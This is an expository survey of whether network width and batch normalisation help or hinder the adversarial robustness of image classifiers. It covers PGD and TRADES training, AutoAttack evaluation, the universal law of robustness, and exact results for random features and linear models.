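# Whether wider networks and batch normalisation help or hinder adversarial robustness

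## Adversarial training, network width and batch normalisation explained

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each of several classes, and chooses the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary pictures, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make them choose the wrong class. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures chosen at each stage of training to be hard for the network at that stage.

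How well adversarial training protects a network depends partly on the network's design. Theorems and experiments on two design choices, width and batch normalisation, have reached conflicting conclusions. Width is the number of units in each layer. Batch normalisation is a type of layer that rescales the signals inside the network using averages over a batch of training images.

### Adversarial examples

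Write $f_\theta$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ very close to $x$ that the network puts in the wrong class. "Very close" usually means that $x'$ lies in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$:

$$B(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

Most of the work on width and normalisation uses the maximum norm ($p=\infty$), under which $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value separately. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The usual $\epsilon$ there is 8/255, which lets each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white, researchers allow 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs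 in 1,000 classes, papers use both 4/255 and 8/255, and accuracies at the two sizes are not comparable.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on ordinary MNIST digits to 99.2% accuracy, but a simple one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a linear classifier how such small changes can do so much. The classifier computes a score $w^\top x$ and decides by its sign. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $w^\top\delta$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the worst choice moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the shift is

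$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w^\top\delta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this equals $\epsilon mn$. The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

Suppose a linear classifier takes a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, and every weight has size 0.01. Moving a single input by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.0003. Moving every input by that amount in the worst direction shifts it by about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. A classifier's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that it will withstand an attack. In a linear classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon=0.25$.

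They went further and argued that deep networks fail because they too behave almost linearly around an input. That part has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along the line from an image to its adversarial version, and found that the line crosses more bends in the function than a line in a random direction does. The linear case still proves that many inputs with small weights are enough for adversarial examples to exist. (The $n$ in it counts inputs, and has nothing to do with the width of a network.)

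### Attacks and adversarial training

To attack a network whose parameters are known, one looks for the point in the ball where the loss $L$ is highest; the loss is the quantity that training pushes down, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The fast gradient sign method, from the same 2014 paper, takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, usually from a random starting point in the ball:

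$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\!\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\right).$$

Here $\Pi$ is projection back into the ball. For the maximum norm, this means clipping any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$.

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around this attack:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

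The expectation being minimised is the adversarial risk, which is the average loss when each input is changed in the worst way within the ball. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven PGD steps of size 2 with $\epsilon=8$, on the 0–255 scale. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

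PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. As evidence in its favour, 100,000 random restarts on each of several images ended at very similar losses for that image. A classical theorem justifies updating the parameters at the maximising point, although its conditions do not strictly hold for networks with the usual kinked activation functions. In the experiments, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

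The phrase "adversarial training" covers more than one loss, and a result about width or normalisation under one of them need not carry over to another. The min-max problem above uses adversarial images only. Mixed-batch training keeps a share of clean images:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(f_\theta(x),y)+\kappa\,L(f_\theta(x'),y),$$

where the mixing weight $\kappa$ is the share of the loss that falls on adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues used one half, as did Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, who write the mixing weight as $\lambda$.

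A third form adds to the clean loss a penalty for instability, with a penalty weight $\lambda$ that can be as large as one likes. The best-known version is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

$$L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big).$$

$D$ measures how far the network's output on the altered image differs from its output on the clean one. The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so a network can keep it low by giving the same wrong answer to both. Papers write the penalty weight differently, which can confuse comparisons. Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$, so their usual setting of $1/\lambda=6$ is $\lambda=6$ in the convention used here. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training that needs less computation, calls the same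 factor $\beta$ and takes $D$ to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions.

The penalty weight has a large effect on accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, consider a penalty equal to the rise in loss, $L(f_\theta(x'),y)-L(f_\theta(x),y)$. Adding $\lambda$ times this penalty to the clean loss gives $(1-\lambda)L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda L(f_\theta(x'),y)$. This is mixed-batch training with $\kappa=\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1, and training on adversarial images alone when $\lambda=1$. The identity does not hold for the TRADES penalty, so TRADES with $\lambda=1$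 is not equivalent to the min-max problem.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. Wu and colleagues split robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change the predicted class. They use "perturbation stability" for the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the predicted class is correct. Stability means little without clean accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but useless. The split helps with the width question because a design change can raise clean accuracy and lower stability, or the reverse, which robust accuracy alone does not show.

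A measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed where the one used failed. This is the reason to prefer figures from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, over figures from PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is its fixed step size, which the user has to guess. The other is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is

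$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is near 1, every other $p_i$ is near 0, and the gradient vanishes; in computer arithmetic it can round to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores of a network by a large constant produces this state without changing a single one of its decisions. Any design change that happens to inflate a network's scores can therefore look like a gain in robustness when PGD does the measuring.

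AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

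Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell modestly for ordinary adversarial training, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and for TRADES, from 56.43% to 53.08%. Kim and Wang had reported 57.23% for a competing defence, slightly above TRADES, but its accuracy fell to 34.22% under AutoAttack. Differences of a few points under PGD can therefore be artefacts of the attack, and many of the effects debated for width and normalisation are of that size. AutoAttack has since become the usual test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, already used it for more than 120 defences in 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

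### Width, parameters and double descent

Depth is the number of layers in a network, and width is the number of units in each. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and the units of each layer are grouped into channels, one per filter. Width then means the number of channels. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with $c$ channels in and $c$ out has $9c^2$ weights, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, whereas doubling the depth only doubles it.

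Much of the evidence on width comes from the WideResNet family, in which a widening factor multiplies the number of channels in every stage after the first layer. WideResNet-34-10, which is popular in adversarial training, has 34 layers and a factor of 10. Its last stage has 640 channels, and one layer there has about 3.7 million weights. At a factor of 1, the same layer would have 64 channels and about 37,000 weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this one layer of the wide network has over seventy times as many weights as there are training images.

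A network with more parameters than training examples is overparametrised. The random features model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen, and theorists use it because they can solve it. They measure its overparametrisation by the ratio $N/n$ of hidden units to training examples. An overparametrised network can usually interpolate, which means fitting every training label exactly, including any that are wrong. Classical statisticians advised against this. They expected a growing model's test error to fall at first, because the model can express more of the true pattern, and then to rise, because it starts to fit noise.

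*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) proposed a longer curve, called double descent. Test error rises as the model approaches the size at which it can only just fit all the training data, then falls again beyond that size. For a problem with $K$ classes, *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) puts the theoretical threshold near $K$ times the number of training examples, which for CIFAR-10 would be half a million parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the error peaks at the threshold because the model has just enough freedom to fit the sample, which makes the fit very sensitive to noise in the labels. A much larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, and training may settle on a smoother fit.

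The same text warns that double descent does not imply that larger models always generalise better. The curve has been proved for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) acknowledges, there is still no complete theory for neural networks. The curve also describes ordinary test error, and adversarial risk need not follow it, because a function can take the right values at typical inputs and still be steep around them.

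The Lipschitz constant makes this steepness precise. It is the smallest number $L_f$ for which

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le L_f\,\|x'-x\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. A local Lipschitz constant requires this only within a neighbourhood, such as the ball $B(x,\epsilon)$. For the linear score above, with distance in the maximum norm, the constant is exactly $\|w\|_1$. If a two-class network decides by the sign of $f$, and $|f(x)|$ is larger than $\epsilon L_f$, no allowed perturbation can change its answer. Robustness thus depends on the constant relative to the margin $|f(x)|$. Halving every score halves the constant and leaves all decisions as they were, so a smaller Lipschitz constant is not by itself evidence of a more robust classifier.

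### Batch normalisation

Training usually proceeds on batches of a few dozen to a few hundred images at a time. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a layer that standardises each signal over the current batch. For a signal with values $a_1,\dots,a_m$ in the batch, let $\mu_B$ be their mean and $\sigma_B^2$ their variance. During training the layer outputs

$$\mathrm{BN}(a_i)=\gamma\,\frac{a_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+c}}+\beta .$$

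The tiny constant $c$ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with the other parameters, so the network can undo the standardisation if that lowers the loss. In convolutional networks, each channel has its own mean and variance, computed over all positions in all images of the batch.

At test time the answer for one image should not depend on which other images happen to arrive with it. The layer then uses a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ accumulated during training:

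$$\mathrm{BN}(a)=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}\,a+\Big(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}\Big).$$

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each signal by one fixed number and adds another. The trained network is therefore a different function from the one the optimiser adjusted, and the two agree well only if test images produce signals with about the same mean and variance as the training batches did.

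Three other normalisation layers average within a single image, so they don't mix information between images. Layer normalisation, from *Layer Normalization* (2016), takes the mean and variance over all channels and positions. Instance normalisation takes them over the positions of one channel. Group normalisation, from *Group Normalization* (2018), lies between these and takes them over the positions of a group of channels.

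Batch normalisation spread because it made training faster and more reliable. Using it, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading ImageNet model in one fourteenth of the training steps. Why it works has been harder to establish. Ioffe and Szegedy credited it with reducing "internal covariate shift", the drift in each layer's inputs as earlier layers change. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this by reintroducing the drift, adding shifting noise after every normalisation layer. The networks trained almost as well as they did without the noise. They concluded that batch normalisation instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, which lets the optimiser take larger steps. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, likewise named larger learning rates, which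 set the size of these steps, as the main benefit.

In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) disputed the learning-rate account for residual networks, the dominant design in image classification. A residual block adds its computation to a copy of its own input. At the start of training, the variance of the signal doubles with every block if there is no normalisation. Batch normalisation reduces this growth to about 1 per block, so each block in a deep network begins as a small correction to its input. When De and Smith removed the normalisation and put a single adjustable multiplier, starting at zero, on each block's computation, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.6% with batch normalisation. They also found that at small batch sizes the best learning rate was about the same with and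 without normalisation, which is hard to reconcile with the learning-rate account as the main explanation for these networks.

That experiment matters for robustness because it shows that a network can remain trainable without the layer. Brock, De and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to large networks in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*. Their normaliser-free networks standardise the weights instead of the signals and cap the size of each update. The best of them reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet without extra data, a record at the time. Researchers can therefore compare adversarial training with and without batch normalisation using networks that both train well.

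### The two disputes

Researchers long thought that adversarial training needed wide networks. Mądry and colleagues argued that withstanding attacks takes more capacity than classifying clean images, and most later researchers adopted their much wider network by default. Wu and colleagues then found that, with the penalty weight held fixed, perturbation stability fell steadily as networks widened, and a widening factor of 5 gave slightly higher robust accuracy than a factor of 10.

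Batch normalisation entered adversarial training as a standard part of residual networks. Wang and colleagues removed it and got higher accuracy on both clean and adversarial ImageNet images. They attributed the lower accuracy with batch normalisation to the difficulty of fitting one set of averages to both kinds of image. Other theorems or experiments favour the older practice on both network width and batch normalisation.

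## The case that robustness requires many parameters

Mądry and colleagues had only experimental evidence for their view that withstanding attacks takes extra capacity. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) made the idea precise in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They considered $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, each with a random label of 1 or −1, and a two-layer network with $k$ hidden neurons that fits every label. They conjectured that the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $\sqrt{n/k}$.

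About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit the labels, since each neuron has $d$ weights. At that size, the conjectured Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt d$. Reducing it to order 1 takes about $n$ neurons, one per data point, so a smooth fit needs about $d$ times as many neurons as one that only has to match the labels.

The data themselves do not stand in the way. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so a smooth function through all of them exists. With one neuron per point it is easy to write down:

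$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}10\,y_i\max(x_i\cdot x-0.9,\,0).$$

Each term is zero except in a small cap around its own point, the caps do not overlap, and the Lipschitz constant is 10. The conjecture is in effect that no arrangement does much better than this one. When Bubeck and colleagues trained networks on such data, the steepest gradient stayed roughly constant as $d$ grew if $k=n$, and rose in proportion to $\sqrt d$ if $k=10n/d$. They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as $n$ close to $d$.

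### The universal law

A year later Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with $p$ parameters. Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise. Write $g(x)$ for the average label at $x$, and $\sigma^2$ for the average variance of the labels around $g$. A model that had learned $g$ perfectly would have a mean squared training error of about $\sigma^2$. A model with a training error of $\sigma^2-\eta$ or less, for some positive $\eta$, has fitted part of the noise as well. The theorem is that, with high probability, every such model in the class satisfies

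$$L_f\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Distances here are Euclidean, and the inputs have length of about 1. Fitting $n$ labels takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes roughly $nd$. In a two-layer network $p$ is about $kd$, which gives back the conjectured $\sqrt{n/k}$.

The proof starts with a single function $f$, chosen independently of the data, and random labels of 1 and −1. In high dimension, a smooth function of a random input rarely differs from its mean by much more than $L_f/\sqrt d$. For at least one of the two labels, the probability that $f$ is close to it is therefore below about $\exp(-d/L_f^2)$. Roughly half of the $n$ data points have that label, so the probability that $f$ fits all the labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L_f^2)$.

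A model class offers many functions to choose from. If it holds $M$ functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the probability that at least one fits is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$M\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\log M-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big).$$

This probability is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/\log M$. A network with $p$ weights can express infinitely many functions, but a fine grid of weight settings closely approximates all of them, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is about $p$, up to logarithmic factors. Replacing $\log M$ with $p$ gives the law. For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke showed that a model with training error below $\sigma^2-\eta$ must correlate with the noise in the labels. They then bounded the probability of that correlation in the same way.

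The argument applies to every function in the class, regardless of how it was found, so adversarial training cannot avoid it. Pruning a large network afterwards does not avoid it either, because if only $s$ weights remain, $s$ replaces $p$, and the size of the original network enters only through a logarithm.

The law concerns the number of parameters, though, not width specifically. For a network of $D$ layers, the general bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which favours depth if taken at face value. Bubeck and Sellke doubt that this advantage is real, because it almost disappears when the product of the layers' norms is kept within reasonable limits. The law is specifically about width only in shallow networks, where widening the layers is the only way to add parameters.

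### What the proof assumes

The concentration property in the first step of the proof is called isoperimetry. For some constant $c$, every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L_f$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL_f^2}\Big).$$

Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and mixtures of these all satisfy the isoperimetry assumption. It is unclear whether natural images come close enough, which matters because the factor of $d$ in the formula depends on this assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it and obtains a weaker bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$, under which a smooth fit need not require more parameters than a rough one. The same paper also gives a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters, but for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions this is only 1.004.

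Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studied data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The full bound still holds when $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most $61n$, which means fewer than 800,000 parameters for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. For larger models the guarantee weakens towards order $n\sqrt d/p$, and Peter constructed distributions for which this weakening does occur in extremely large model classes. Heavier tails would therefore weaken the law for networks near the size $nd$, the size that matters in this debate.

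The law also requires the weights to be bounded by some polynomial in $n$ and $d$. Without a limit, a single real number could encode a huge number of functions, so the parameter count would not restrict what the network can represent. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network, with a very contrived activation function, that violates the law in this way. In practice the condition is mild. For two-layer networks, *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) had already settled the original conjecture under a similar limit. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, has now removed the limit for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, though the bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel, so a smooth function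 can have only shallow ones, however large the weights are. For general activations the conjecture remains largely open.

The remaining assumption is that the labels contain noise. Without noise, the class might happen to contain a smooth function that matches $g$ everywhere, and no lower bound on the class's size would follow. CIFAR-10 labels are not random in any obvious sense. Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting $\sigma^2$ as the difficult part of the task, roughly the error rate of a reasonably good ordinary model. The theorem does not cover this interpretation.

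### The law in numbers

For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 1.4 for a network with 80 million parameters and about 0.75 for one with 270 million.

Neither figure is much of a restriction. Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere lie about 1.4 apart, so any function that equals 1 at one of them and −1 at the other has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. The ignored constants also matter. Peter's version of the law includes them, and its factor in front of $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is at most 1/512 for Gaussian data. The law is much more informative about how the required size grows with $n$ and $d$ than about whether a given network is large enough.

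The number of parameters the law requires depends on how small the Lipschitz constant has to be. Suppose a typical pixel in CIFAR-10 differs from its average by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that moves every pixel by 8/255 then moves the image by about an eighth of its typical distance from the average image. If a network outputs 1 or −1 on its training images, an attack must change the output by 1 to flip the decision, so a Lipschitz constant of 8 in the law's units is small enough. Setting $\sqrt{nd/p}$ equal to 8 gives $p$ of about 2.4 million, which is less than a single layer in the last stage of WideResNet-34-10. By this rough estimate, the networks commonly used for adversarial training have long had more parameters than the law requires.

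The figure for $d$ is itself in dispute. The number of pixel values is an upper limit, but natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective dimension". They cite estimates of just over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. They also warn that these may not be the right numbers, since data confined to a small region behave, for the purposes of isoperimetry, as if their dimension were larger. The choice changes the required size enormously:

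| Dataset | Training images | Dimension | $nd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 (pixels) | 47 million |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10 (estimated) | 600,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 (pixel values) | 154 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 200,000 (pixel values) | 2.8 trillion |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 2,000 (a hundredth of that) | 28 billion |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 40 (estimated) | 560 million |

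In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy in those experiments jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives a threshold of 1 to 10 million parameters, which includes 3 million but is well above the jump. The classical rule of one parameter per training example gives 60,000, which is nearer to the jump but far below 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke compared both predictions with the whole range from 200,000 to 3 million and judged the law far more accurate.

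For ImageNet, they took the effective dimension to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because nobody had trained a large enough network. But if the effective dimension is 40, an estimate they also cite, 560 million parameters would be enough. The 14 million images make up the full ImageNet collection. The 1,000-class version that researchers usually train on has about a tenth as many, so using it would lower every ImageNet figure in the table about tenfold.

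### A version for classifiers

The law bounds the Lipschitz constant of a real-valued output, whereas an attacker tries to change the classifier's decision. Rescaling a network's scores changes this constant but not the decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring robustness in input space. Its measure, "class stability" $S(f)$, is the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier puts in a different class.

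They proved a corresponding law for any finite set of classifiers, with $p$ now standing for the logarithm of their number. If a classifier's training error is at least $\eta$ below the lowest true error rate that any member of the set achieves, then, up to constants and a term that vanishes in high dimension,

$$S(f)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

When $p$ is close to $n$, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. Keeping this distance constant while fitting the data this closely requires $p$ of order $nd$, as before. The theorem also covers classifiers with discontinuous scores, such as networks with step-function activations.

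Networks with continuous weights form an infinite set. A grid of weight settings cannot represent them all, because a tiny change in the weights can flip every decision when scores are close to zero. Von Berg and colleagues therefore extended the argument using the average of $|g(x)|/L_g$, where $g$ is now the network's score and $L_g$ its Lipschitz constant. This quantity, which they call normalised co-stability, never exceeds class stability and satisfies a law of the same form.

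Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate class stability, they attacked each image with growing perturbations until the predicted class changed. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding on perturbation stability under adversarial training, but the experiments were very different. Von Berg and colleagues used ordinary training, averaged the distances at which predictions changed, and used fully connected networks whose test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%. Their result supports the claim that width helps in ordinary training, but is weak evidence about adversarial training.

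They also tested artificial Gaussian inputs. With low variance, stability again rose and levelled off. When they raised the variance, which weakens the concentration that the proof relies on, stability fell at the largest widths. They regard this result as preliminary, but it suggests that the benefit of size depends on the data as well as the network.

### Models that do not fit the noise

The law applies only to models that fit their training labels below the noise level, and a robust model need not do this, as Bubeck and Sellke themselves point out. Stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would avoid the law's conclusion, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks. They conjecture that versions of the law may hold without noise, but proving one would require analysing which functions training algorithms produce, because counting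 the functions a network can express would no longer be enough.

There is also some doubt about whether a smooth fit to noisy labels is worth having. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up the link between the law and robust generalisation, which Bubeck and Sellke had called a "fantastic open problem". Let $T$ be the training error on clean inputs, and let an attack move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$. The attack changes the output by at most $L_f\epsilon$, so the training error under attack is at most $(\sqrt T+L_f\epsilon)^2$. On new data no model can have an expected error below $\sigma^2$. The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

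$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt T+L_f\epsilon\big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2=0.1$, a perfect fit and $L_f\epsilon=0.1$, the robust training error is at most 0.01 and the robust test error is at least 0.1. The smoother the fit to the noise, the more the training error understates the test error. A network can therefore have as many parameters as the law requires, and a small Lipschitz constant, even when much of its apparent robustness comes from images it has memorised.

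Results on robust memorisation do not assume noise. In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) asked how wide a ReLU network must be to fit any dataset of $n$ points robustly, giving the correct label everywhere within a radius $r$ of each point, when points with different labels are at least $\delta$ apart. If the width $k is smaller than the data dimension, this is always possible when $r/\delta$ is below a constant times $n^{-2/(k-6)}$, where the constant shrinks as the dimension grows. It is impossible for some datasets when $r/\delta$ is above a constant times $n^{-2/k}$. For a radius that does not shrink as the dataset grows, a width of order $\log n$ is therefore both necessary and sufficient, whereas ordinary memorisation needs only a fixed width, such as 7 or 12.

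The theorem confirms that robustness requires extra width, but very little. With Egosi and colleagues' constants and $n = 50{,}000$, their impossibility result rules out only widths of 1 and 2. Their narrow networks are also extremely deep, with a number of layers proportional to $n$, so low width does not mean few parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) counts parameters directly. Memorising $n$ points takes about $\sqrt n$ parameters, and robust memorisation takes no more than that while the radius is small compared with the separation, but the number rises as the radius grows. None of this shows that training would find such a network, or that the network would classify new images correctly.

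### Enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

Under the law, a model that fits noise must be large to be smooth, but this leaves open whether a large trained model will be smooth. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, answered this question for two solvable models and got opposite answers.

They measure robustness by the sensitivity $\|x\|\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$ at a new input $x$. To first order, the largest change an attack can cause in the output is this sensitivity times the attack's relative size. A model counts as robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the dataset and the dimension grow.

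For the random features model with ordinary training on noisy labels, they proved that sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, however many hidden units the model has. Extra units don't help because two effects cancel. The trained output weights depend on the inverse of a matrix of similarities between training points, and this inverse shrinks because the matrix's entries grow in proportion to the number of units. The term that connects the gradient at the new input to the training points grows at the same rate as those entries. The proof needs inputs of high dimension relative to the number of examples, and an activation function with a nonzero average slope, such as tanh.

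The other model is the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to a network around its starting weights that describes wide networks in "lazy" training, where the weights barely move. For a two-layer network with an even activation function ($\phi(-t)=\phi(t)$), Bombari and colleagues proved that sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to a logarithm. This matches the law's lower bound, so $nd$ parameters are both necessary and sufficient in this setting. The proof covers only networks whose number of neurons is at most a constant multiple of the input dimension, and few practical networks use even activations. In simulations on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, sensitivity kept falling as network size increased for $\phi(t)=t^2$. For tanh on the artificial data, it levelled off about ten times higher.

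Whether extra parameters helped therefore depended on the activation function. Both theorems concern ordinary training, which, unlike adversarial training, does not push the model towards small gradients. Even with the first layer frozen, adversarial training can produce different output weights.

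## The case that extra parameters harm robustness: the random features model

A random features model is a network with a frozen first layer, which makes its adversarial training simple enough to solve exactly. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived a formula for the model's adversarial risk after adversarial training and found that extra hidden units often raise this risk. Their method extends earlier work on linear regression, where the effect of an attack is easier to see.

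### Linear models

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied a linear predictor with one coefficient for each of $p$ inputs. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the label is $\beta\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$. An attacker who may move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon$ does most damage by moving it along the coefficient vector $\theta$, in whichever direction enlarges the existing error. This adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|$ to the size of the error, so adversarial training minimises

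$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i-\theta\cdot x_i|+\epsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2 .$$

The adversarial risk on new data has a similar form. The error $y-\theta\cdot x$ is Gaussian with variance $s^2=\tau^2+\|\theta-\beta\|^2$, and its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{AR}(\theta)=s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\|\theta\|\,s+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

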